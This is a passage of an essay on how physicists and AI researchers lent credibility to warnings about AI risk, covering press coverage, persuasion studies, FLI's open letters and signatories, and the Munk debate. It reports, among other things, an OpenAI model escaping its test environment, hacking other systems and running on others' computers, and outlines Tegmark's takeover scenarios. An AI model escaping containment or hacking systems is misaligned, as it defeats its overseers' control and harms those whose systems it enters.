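The press reversed this order. ITPro's headline, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, named only Hawking, and the founders of DeepMind appeared well down the page. Gizmodo opened with Hawking, Musk and "many other prominent figures". A news report on Phys.org, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), began its list of signatories with "famous physicist Stephen Hawking". BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* put a video of Hawking at the top and mentioned "AI experts" in passing, without naming any. An AI researcher who was an early signatory restored the original order in The Conversation, writing that top AI researchers had signed the letter "as well as" Hawking and Musk, whom he put in brackets.

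An editor's choice of Hawking's name is understandable, since most readers had heard of him and very few had heard of the president of an association of AI researchers. But the choice also affected what readers learned about the letter. The letter recommends research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Its most ominous phrase is "potential pitfalls", and it does not mention extinction. The BBC report added the extinction warning from Hawking's interview of the month before, including his line about the end of the human race. The Register did the same, although it told readers that the letter was considerably more upbeat than his and Musk's own warnings.

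Readers saw a letter about research priorities together with Hawking's prediction of extinction. His fame drew attention to the letter, and the researchers' signatures made his prediction look like the opinion of their field.

Some of the people involved were unhappy with the coverage. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that it was partly meant to calm the hysteria. An AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", he said. He was more concerned about software that is faulty or does more than it should, and the article gave the example of a mortgage company's system that searches too far into an applicant's data and breaks privacy law. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

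FLI was not entirely a victim of bad reporting, however. Its announcement listed the BBC and CNET as "sample media coverage", the same two outlets that Popular Science had held up as examples of how to make a fool of oneself. The Popular Science writer also had to add an update after Musk promised $10 million for research grants that FLI would administer and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. In it, the writer admitted to having underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Selman could accurately say what he had meant by signing the letter, but he could not speak for FLI, which had published it.

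The pattern seems to have lasted. Nerlich reviewed about 200 British newspaper articles that mentioned both AI and existential risk. Rees featured heavily after he co-founded CSER in 2012, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Hawking followed in 2014, and then Musk, while Bostrom appeared throughout. Insiders became prominent only in 2023, when the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to give warnings. Nerlich's review was a blog post based on a single search, and "existential risk" is the vocabulary of Rees and Bostrom, so the search was bound to favour them. Still, the results fit the coverage of the January letter.

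### What a trusted name does to a message

Psychologists were studying the effect of a trusted name long before the debate over superintelligence, and one of the earliest experiments included a physicist among its named sources. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) asked Yale history students for their opinions on several topics. Five days later the students read four articles, each with its supposed source printed at the end. The wording of each article was the same for all students, but some saw it attributed to a trusted source and others to a distrusted one.

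One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a workable nuclear-powered submarine. Some students saw it attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against about 1% for *Pravda*. Hovland and Weiss measured the net change of opinion, which is the share of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion minus the share who moved away from it. The net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. Across all four topics in the study, it was 23% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones.

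The students also took a four-question quiz on the facts in the articles. They averaged 3.36 correct answers after reading a trusted source and 3.26 after a distrusted one, a difference small enough to be chance. So the name changed what students believed but had no clear effect on how much they learned, which is roughly what critics of borrowed authority fear.

However, the experiment is weaker evidence about Hawking than it first appears. The main results come from 61 students, and only 25 of them read the submarine article under Oppenheimer's name. The comparison with *Pravda* also reflects students' distrust of *Pravda* in 1951. Above all, nuclear power was close to Oppenheimer's field, so the students had good reason to listen to him. Testing whether his authority extended to other subjects would have required putting his name on an article such as the one about the steel shortage. On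 the future of cinemas, readers changed their opinions slightly more when the article was attributed to a gossip columnist who wrote about films than when it was attributed to *Fortune* magazine, the trusted source.

The effect also faded. Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again after four weeks, and by then the source's credibility no longer made a difference, according to the textbook summary in Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*. In later research, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues wrote that persuasion by a highly credible source typically decays, while a less credible source has a smaller effect at first but loses less of it. One explanation is that people remember a claim longer than they remember who made it. The effect of a single headline about Hawking should therefore have faded within weeks, but reporters named him in story after story, which kept reminding his audience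 of the source.

Recent experiments on AI have found much smaller effects of the messenger, or none. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a good or bad account of AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to read nothing. They then asked for opinions of that effect on a scale from −100 to 100. The change from the group that read nothing was as follows:

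| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People responded strongly to the content of the message but hardly at all to who delivered it. Of the many outcomes that Brodeur and his colleagues measured, the messenger affected only one, people's preference for a fridge with AI in it, and with so many outcomes that result could easily be due to chance. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups were in a sense hearing from scientists. The scientist was also not famous. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reported a similar result from more than 1,500 Americans who read about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, regardless of whether the label credited an AI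 or a human expert.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the same warning about extinction is more persuasive under a famous physicist's name than under an AI researcher's name or no name. Researchers have instead varied the message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people different kinds of headlines about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion raised its median estimate of existential risk from uncontrolled AI development from 50% to 70%. Because everyone attended the same event, the result cannot show how much the speaker contributed.

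*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the closest thing to a test of Hawking's influence, a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI risk. The group showed each of ten news items about AI risk to 50 people and asked them before and afterwards how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Two of the items, a CNN video and a CNBC article, were about Hawking. A commenter, Geoffrey Miller, noticed that the video had done especially well and suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that the article was also mostly about Hawking but hadn't done especially well, and that most of the video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Kraus's argument is stronger, but the study couldn't have isolated the effect of Hawking's name anyway,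 because it had no control group and the ten items differed in almost everything.

Famous names may matter less when there is an actual event to describe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on conservative and liberal focus groups, whose members turned a dial as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the reason to worry about catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men with an account of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and found a "sizable persuasive effect". It published no figures and had also changed other parts of the script, so the result is suggestive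 at best. In 2014 there had been no such incident, so a reporter who wanted to make the danger seem real had little to cite except the people who believed in it.

Surveys of trust give outsiders some encouragement. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported that Americans trusted independent scientists but not chief executives. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has an interest in the answer, found that a fifth of American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, but that others trusted sources including AI researchers at universities. A university cosmologist is independent but doesn't research AI, and it isn't clear which of the two matters to people. People can also accept a warning from somebody they distrust. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents took Musk's warnings seriously,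 but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

### Getting a hearing

The physicists' defenders can reply that fame only got the argument a hearing, and that it then had to succeed on its merits. Muehlhauser's article for the World Economic Forum used fame this way. He began with the recent comments by Musk and Hawking, because they had prompted the public's questions, then went straight to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. Nothing after the first sentence required the reader to know who Hawking was.

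The Yale experiment can't count against this defence, because Hovland and Weiss gave the articles to students who had to read them. Outside a classroom, hardly anybody gets to the argument unless something draws them to it. Groups worried about AI have started recruiting content creators to attract that attention, including people who normally make videos about romance novels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Presumably no viewer considers a reviewer of romance novels an authority on AI, so such a person contributes little besides an audience. Hawking had both an audience and a reputation for genius, so it is difficult to say which of them gave his warnings their influence.

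One way to judge a particular warning is to remove the name and see what argument remains. Hawking's Reddit answers would still contain Omohundro's argument if they were anonymous, and a reader could still check it for flaws. "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?" contains no argument apart from the names. Time's *5 Very Smart People Who Think Artificial Intelligence Could Bring the Apocalypse* falls between the two. Its title offers intelligence as the qualification, and none of the five was included as an AI researcher, but the article gave a sentence or two of reasoning for most of them, such as Barrat's point that a machine pursuing goals would compete with people for resources. It also credited Hawking alone with a newspaper article he had written with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, which left out Russell, the only AI researcher among the four.

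The sceptics' standing needs the same scrutiny. ITPro ended its report on the letter by saying that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, had called concerns about AI "misguided". It gave no reason for his view, so readers had only his job title to go on. Selman told Popular Science that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood the problem of complexity better than newcomers did, which is an appeal to seniority. He then argued that some problems grow exponentially harder, so extra computing power gets a machine very little further. Readers can assess that argument without knowing how long he had worked at Cornell. He also thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians. They have since become very good at both, which his decades in the field had not led him to expect.

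The habit of citing a speaker's fame continued after insiders began giving the warnings. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, it introduced the question with Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, and described him as a Nobel laureate and the "godfather of AI". Readers cannot learn from either title how he arrived at the number. Three of the five experts said there was no such risk.

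The defence also rests on the assumption that a hearing has no downside. Public attention is limited, and a famous advocate can move one danger ahead of others that have an equally good case but no famous advocate. The AI researcher who wrote about signing the 2015 letter made a version of this point when he called climate change and the financial crisis more imminent dangers. A hearing is also of little use if the audience never gets the argument. People who read the BBC's report of that letter learned that Hawking thought AI might end the human race and might redesign itself faster and faster, but not why such a machine would harm anyone, which he explained on Reddit nine months later.

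## How physicist advocates recruited machine learning researchers

Having AI researchers sign the warning was the obvious way to answer the objection that the wrong people were giving it. FLI had to find them elsewhere, because none of its five founders was then an established AI researcher. Tegmark describes the institute's founding in the epilogue to his 2017 book, which SuperSummary's *Life 3.0* summarises. He started it with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and a Harvard student, Viktoriya Krakovna, to practise "technological stewardship". The other founders were Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Krakovna was working on a doctorate in statistics at the time and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

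The physicist advocates invited leading machine learning researchers to a meeting, wrote a letter that those researchers could accept, gathered signatures from senior figures, listed those names first and published the letter. They did this partly because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted safety research to begin, but each step also helped to answer the objection that physicists lacked credentials in AI. FLI and others used much the same method for the next ten years.

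### A weekend in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven organisers, nine of whom worked in AI, including Russell, the Google research director Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind. The other two were an economist and Tegmark, the only physicist. AI researchers who accepted the committee's invitation were therefore going to a meeting run by the leaders of their own field, regardless of whose idea it had been.

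The programme followed the same principle. Russell spoke on the long-term future of AI, and Richard Sutton and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke on how and when people might create human-level AI. The named speakers and panellists included no working physicists.

The organisers left the most divisive subject, an intelligence explosion, until late. Participants discussed jobs and the economy on Saturday afternoon. On Sunday morning they discussed when human-level AI might arrive, with a note in the programme that questions about whether machines would have goals should wait. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came on Sunday afternoon, after two long breaks on the beach. Its speakers included Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk, but also Bart Selman, who soon afterwards played down the danger of an AI takeover in *Popular Science*.

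FLI kept reporters out and forbade anyone to share another person's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI* noted that FLI didn't announce the conference until it was over. Researchers who feared being quoted in articles illustrated with the Terminator could therefore attend safely. But people who weren't there can't tell how much persuading went on or who persuaded whom.

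### A letter that a sceptic could sign

FLI circulated a draft of its open letter among the people at the conference. Tegmark was looking for common ground between researchers who thought superintelligence was an existential risk and those, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage of the danger was damaging their field's reputation. Signing the final letter committed either group to very little. It begins with AI's potential benefits, including the eradication of disease and poverty. Its strongest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which researchers were unlikely to oppose.

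The more alarming material was in a longer document on research priorities, which FLI attached to the letter. It discussed losing control of a superintelligence by quoting Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft and a former president of AAAI, the main association of AI researchers.

The word "recruited" may also overstate FLI's influence on researchers such as Horvitz. He and Selman had chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, five years before FLI existed, and the letter cites that panel as a forerunner. FLI gave such people an occasion to speak together in public about a subject they were already considering.

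The order of the signatures on the Future of Life Institute's letter makes it look as if it came from the AI profession. *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue, when it had nearly 7,000 signatures. The editors wrote that the earliest signatories appeared "in order and as they signed", but the names are grouped so neatly by occupation that somebody presumably arranged them. The first 35 all belong to people in AI, including two doctoral students who are listed above Musk, Rees and Hawking. They are followed by five technology entrepreneurs and investors, including Musk, then professors of other subjects, then the staff of institutes that study existential risk. Wilczek is 98th, and Tegmark, whom the letter named as the contact for questions, is 100th.

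LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are 11th, 12th and 13th on the Future of Life Institute's own list, but none of them is among the nearly 80 people in the conference photograph. FLI therefore also gained the support of senior researchers who had probably not been in San Juan. LeCun's support was a notable success because he spent part of the same year complaining about people who made predictions about AI without having contributed to it.

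LeCun signed without coming round to Hawking's view, and so did Etzioni, the 15th signatory, so nobody could fairly use their names as evidence that insiders expected a catastrophe. However, the letter did contradict one of the sceptics' arguments. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars depended on the claim that nobody could do productive work on the problem yet, whereas the signatories stated that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". They could mean research on law, employment or software verification, so the statement doesn't quite address Ng's claim, but it was a reply from people with credentials as good as his.

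FLI followed up in May with *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), which presented Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers to FLI's readers. Krakovna began by complaining that the media focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Gates, two of whom were FLI advisers, and asked what AI researchers thought.

She called Alexander's article a "comprehensive review" of prominent AI researchers' opinions, but it was not comprehensive, given how he had chosen them. She also reprinted his rejection of bans on AI research. Rejecting such bans was part of how FLI was reassuring researchers in 2015.

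### The principles of 2017

FLI used a more formal method at its second large conference, in 2017 at Asilomar in California. Small groups discussed a draft list of principles, rewrote some and added others. FLI says it then surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

A 90% approval threshold gives any minority larger than a tenth a veto, and the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) reflects this. The principle on catastrophic and existential risks requires planning "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility will read this as a call for an enormous effort, but someone who thinks the chance is practically zero can also accept it, because an expected impact of almost nothing calls for almost no planning. Another principle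 begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, which people can accept without believing that AI will advance very far.

*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists LeCun, Bengio, Russell and Hassabis among the signatories. FLI now counted AI and robotics researchers separately. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives 1,797 of these researchers and 3,923 others, so a little under a third of the signatories had the credential the sceptics asked for.

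### Five texts and their signatories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave up mild wording in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. The signatories of FLI's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and wrote that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. Bengio and Russell are the first two signatories listed in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*.

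The next text came from a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement about extinction risk from AI, which Meyer (2023) quotes in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Hendrycks kept the statement brief to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

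By 2023, the warning about AI risk no longer depended on physicists' support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reads almost like a point-by-point reply to the credential objection. The signatories it names include the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, two co-authors of the standard deep learning textbook, a co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, and the two most-cited computer scientists. It mentions physicists once, in a list of other professions that had joined in, and names none as a signatory.

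In October 2025, FLI published its own short statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The table compares the five texts. The names are examples, and the counts are the latest available unless marked otherwise.

| Text | What people signed | Leading AI signatories | Physicists | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, January 2015 | Recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls" | Russell, LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis | Hawking, Rees, Wilczek, Tegmark, Aguirre | 11,251 |
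| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 23 principles; existential risks need planning "commensurate with their expected impact" | Russell, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis | Hawking | 5,720 |
| FLI pause letter, March 2023 | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell | Tegmark, Aguirre, John Hopfield | 31,810 |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Russell | Rees, Tegmark, Aguirre | More than 350 at launch |
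| FLI superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Wilczek, John Mather | 134,015 |

Hopfield is a physicist who invented an early kind of neural network, and Mather is an astrophysicist with a Nobel Prize. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Tegmark under "AI Scientists" and Rees and Aguirre under "Other Notable Figures".

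The totals in the last column are a poor guide to expert support. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported about 1,500 signatures on the 2025 statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000. An early copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. Anyone with an internet connection could add to these totals, so they show how widely the institute had publicised the statement.

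Of the two best-known sceptics, FLI won over LeCun only while its wording was mild, and apparently never won over Ng. LeCun signed the first two texts but opposed the pause. The Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed its sentence on extinction, and he does not appear to have signed the 2025 statement. Ng is not among the more than 80 prominent signatories of the 2015 letter, and does not appear to have signed any of the others.

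In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, two months after a pause letter that none of them had backed. The statement was more alarming than the letter, but it didn't call for any particular action, whereas the letter asked these three men to stop work on their next products. For company heads, at least, the demand seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the warning. LeCun rejected both, so he was unlikely to sign any text that mentioned extinction.

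Selman moved in the other direction. He played down the risk of an AI takeover in 2015 but signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement eight years later. AI improved enormously in those years, which could explain his change on its own, though Tegmark and FLI may also have gradually persuaded him, starting in San Juan.

A mild text also has a drawback, because it proves less. The 2015 letter attracted nearly every famous name in the field because it was compatible with nearly every opinion, so the public could learn hardly anything from the names about how likely a catastrophe was. They could learn a good deal more from a signature on the extinction statement. But like Alexander's list, a letter can't show what share of the field agrees.

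FLI also used its earlier, mild texts to support later demands. The pause letter cites near its beginning an Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. The letter calls the principles "widely-endorsed" and complains that this planning is not happening. LeCun had signed the principles in 2017, so his endorsement was now supporting a demand he thought absurd. A cautious researcher might reasonably become more reluctant to sign even mild statements.

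### Ng and LeCun against the pause

In April 2023 Ng and LeCun publicly discussed the pause letter in a conversation reproduced in edited form in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Ng described the signatories as "very smart people" and named Bengio, "our friend", along with Russell and Musk. Neither man argued that the people behind the letter did not build AI, which would have been hard to argue with Bengio's name at the top. The recruitment had worked in the sense that they had to discuss the proposal.

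LeCun first said that delaying research "smacks me of a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate products that could endanger the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but to leave research alone. He said the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press for fear of what people might think if they could read, and had become an intellectual backwater. But he also said OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. If so, his defence of research does not cover the systems the letter was about. He still disagreed with the signatories about timing, since they wanted to intervene before a company trained a system and he wanted to wait until it had something to deploy.

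Ng's objections were practical. He argued that better models would help with education and health care, so a delay would itself do harm. He thought competing companies and countries would not stop voluntarily, and that a law forcing them to would be terrible policy. He preferred more safety research, more transparency, auditing, and public money for basic research. Auditing and public funding for safety research are also among the letter's proposals, which suggests the two sides could have agreed on a different letter.

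He also noted that companies had recently learned to train language models to follow instructions, and that the resulting models produced much less toxic text than the raw ones, though they still made things up. He concluded that people make AI safer by working on it harder. The example supports his conclusion for toxic text, but the proposed pause would not have stopped that sort of work. It applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, so engineers could have gone on improving the models they already had.

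LeCun and Ng both thought human-level AI was far off. LeCun said that a language model trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day, still had a very superficial understanding of the world. He also said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but nobody had built a car that could drive itself everywhere. He still thought it was too early to discuss the safety of human-level machines, because nobody had a blueprint for one. Ng asked what good a six-month pause would do at the start of a fifty-year journey. His objection is strong if human-level AI is fifty years away, but the letter's supporters disputed that estimate.

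Supporters of the pause cited an earlier Asilomar conference as a precedent. At that conference, in 1975, biologists agreed on containment rules for some experiments with DNA. Ng thought the biologists had been right, because a virus could plausibly escape from a laboratory and no government can switch off a virus. He saw no "realistic risk of AI escape". An AI would have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he considered implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. He also argued that governments could order companies to shut down their servers.

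This argument is about the technology, and people could test it. Three years later, the OpenAI agents that hacked another company found a way out onto the internet. They did not outsmart billions of people, so Ng's scenario remains some way off. But he had treated escape and world domination as a single event, and escape has now happened without world domination. Ordering the company to shut down its servers is also less of a safeguard than he supposed once an AI is running on computers whose owners don't know it is there.

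An audience member asked how to interpret the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio. LeCun replied that Bengio was a very good friend with slightly different political opinions, who saw danger in companies controlling a technology for profit. He did not mention any difference over the science. LeCun may have been partly right, since a few weeks later Bengio said that his main concern was the use of AI to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). But Bengio also said in the same interview that the long-term dangers were very serious, and politics alone doesn't explain that. LeCun had once asked whether the people giving warnings were AI researchers, but when Bengio, who plainly was one, gave a warning, LeCun attributed it to Bengio's motives.

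Other insiders had different objections. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, told O'Brien that the talk of extinction relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, thought that distant dangers were drawing attention away from discrimination and hate speech that were already hurting people. Timnit Gebru, her former colleague at Google, criticised FLI's pause letter for the same reason, even though its first footnote cited one of her papers as evidence of the risks.

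The companies did not pause. Six months later, Tegmark, the letter's chief organiser, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop them, and blamed a "race to the bottom". He thereby conceded Ng's point that the proposal was impractical. He still considered the letter a success because it had made it respectable to voice alarm about AI, which means that he valued the signatures more than the pause.

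### False names, disputed readings and celebrities

Open letters that rely on well-known signatories can be undermined by false signatures. In the first days of the pause letter, its online list included people who had never signed, among them LeCun, who had to publicly deny signing it. The error was especially serious because the campaign was trying to show that AI researchers shared its concern. The Future of Life Institute's page now invites anyone listed by mistake to write in. The institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016) describes checking signatures through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only if the institute has been in direct contact with the person or the person has announced it publicly. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact before publishing their names. This was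 easier with its 350 signatories than it would have been with the pause letter's 30,000.

Real signatories can also cause trouble, because they may not accept the organiser's account of what they signed. Selman's complaint in 2015 was an early case. The disagreement was sharper in FLI's press release for the superintelligence statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), where Tegmark declares that "experts want to ban it". Further down the same page, Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark's reading is closer to the text of the statement, which uses the word "prohibition". But Russell was the most valuable kind of recruit, an AI researcher whose knowledge of the field nobody could question, and he did not want his name attached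 to a ban.

Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the poll in the press release, 5% supported the existing lack of regulation, and he seems to have counted everyone else as on his side. In the same poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

FLI and the Center for AI Safety put researchers at the top of their lists, but from the beginning reporters kept giving celebrities more prominence. Kahn's (2023) headline, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, named two businessmen, although the letter's list began with Bengio and Russell. Meyer's headline two months later named Altman, whom the Center for AI Safety had not classed as an AI scientist. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with Harry,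 Meghan and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and named Hinton fourth. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, led with Bengio and Hinton, but it had a local reason to, since both work in Canada.

Reporters had chosen Hawking over Russell in 2015 for the same reason, but in 2025 FLI sought out the famous people itself. Its announcement presents Bannon, the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Hinton and Bengio. Such a list can show that people with different politics share a concern about superintelligence, which may be what a politician needs to know. It also revives the complaint that the campaign had spent ten years answering, since a reader who sees Prince Harry's name first may well question his knowledge of machine learning.

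### The declaration of 2026

FLI's next text suggests that it no longer saw the credential objection as the main obstacle. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out principles on children, jobs, monopolies and legal liability, as well as human control. According to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), the drafters worked on it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bengio and Russell also endorsed it, but Hardin names them after Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The declaration has since gathered endorsements from 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

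According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the organisers deliberately left out leading industry figures such as Altman and Musk because they were worried about concentrated corporate power. In 2015, FLI had put the founders of DeepMind on its organising committee and Musk on its programme. One of those founders, Mustafa Suleyman, has still signed the declaration.

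Most of its principles concern what people want from AI, which a teacher or a pastor can judge without training in machine learning. FLI supported them with a poll of 1,004 likely voters, of whom 80% preferred human control with strong oversight to fast and lightly regulated development. The exception is the ban on superintelligence, which, as in the 2025 statement, would end only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely, along with strong public support. Neither text specifies which scientists would have to agree. A consensus among only those who build AI would depend on many people who work for companies that FLI does not trust, while one that included physicists would again be open to Ng and LeCun's earlier objection.

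## The Munk debate of June 2023

A Canadian charitable foundation has run the Munk debates in Toronto since 2008. On 22 June 2023, in front of a paying audience, Bengio and Tegmark, the pause letter's chief organiser, defended the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun, who had discussed the letter two months earlier with Ng and found that they agreed, opposed the resolution with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell studies abstraction and analogy in AI systems and has written a book on AI for general readers.

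Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, then led about forty minutes of open discussion before the closing statements. The audience at a Munk debate votes at the start and end. The team that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

### How the organisers described a cosmologist

The organisers presented Tegmark as both a physicist and an AI researcher. The event listing, Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called him a "renowned cosmologist and global leader in machine learning research". Griffiths interviewed all four speakers shortly before the debate and, according to the transcript published by The Hub, introduced Tegmark as an MIT professor who used "physics-based techniques" to understand biological and artificial intelligence. On stage, Tegmark was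 described as a professor specialising in machine learning systems, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a running summary of the recording. Afterwards Munk Debates described all four speakers as "AI experts and pioneers", but a podcast description from the following week, Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023), still called Tegmark a cosmologist as well as a leader in machine learning research.

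Tegmark had published some machine learning research by then, so the second label had a basis, though "global leader" is generous. Event listings often flatter speakers and can be careless. This one also presented LeCun as a specialist in mobile robotics and computational neuroscience, which is not what he is famous for. Still, an audience member unfamiliar with the four speakers could have left thinking they had watched four AI researchers disagree.

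Tegmark's partner, Bengio, mattered more than how Tegmark was billed. Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for their work on deep learning, so LeCun could hardly tell this audience that the people giving the warning did not build AI. Neither he nor Mitchell seems to have brought up Tegmark's background. The credential objection still applied to Tegmark, but it would not have helped them in the debate, because an audience that disregarded him would still have had to answer Bengio's arguments.

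### Four arguments and the replies to them

Tegmark began by saying that as technology advanced from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons, a single mistake or attacker could do more damage at each step. Engineers can make a weak technology safe by correcting it after every accident. Tegmark thought this would fail with a machine far smarter than people, because there might be no chance to correct it after the first serious accident.

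He told Griffiths that such a machine could wipe people out in three ways. It might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match human goals, much as people clearing rainforest for money have driven species extinct. It might perfectly obey an owner who, like a mass shooter, wants to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments might hand their decisions to AI because those that refused would lose to those that agreed, leaving people neither in control nor needed.

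The opponents' best reply to the last of these was that a company run by AI would not clearly do better, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their memory or their ability to reason. The other side answered that earlier machines had replaced muscles and left people to work with their brains, whereas superhuman AI would leave them nothing to move on to. That is right if the machine is better at everything. But Tegmark had made this true "by definition", which is not evidence that anyone will build such a machine or how soon.

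LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe. He argued that engineers could not have made a turbojet safe in 1930, before one existed, and that nobody had yet invented the design for human-level AI. He did not expect such a machine to appear suddenly. Engineers would start with a system about as smart as a mouse, keep it where they could switch it off, check that it behaved well, and only then build a smarter one. On stage he proposed a design he called objective-driven AI, in which fixed objectives and safety constraints control what the system does, with something like empathy built in.

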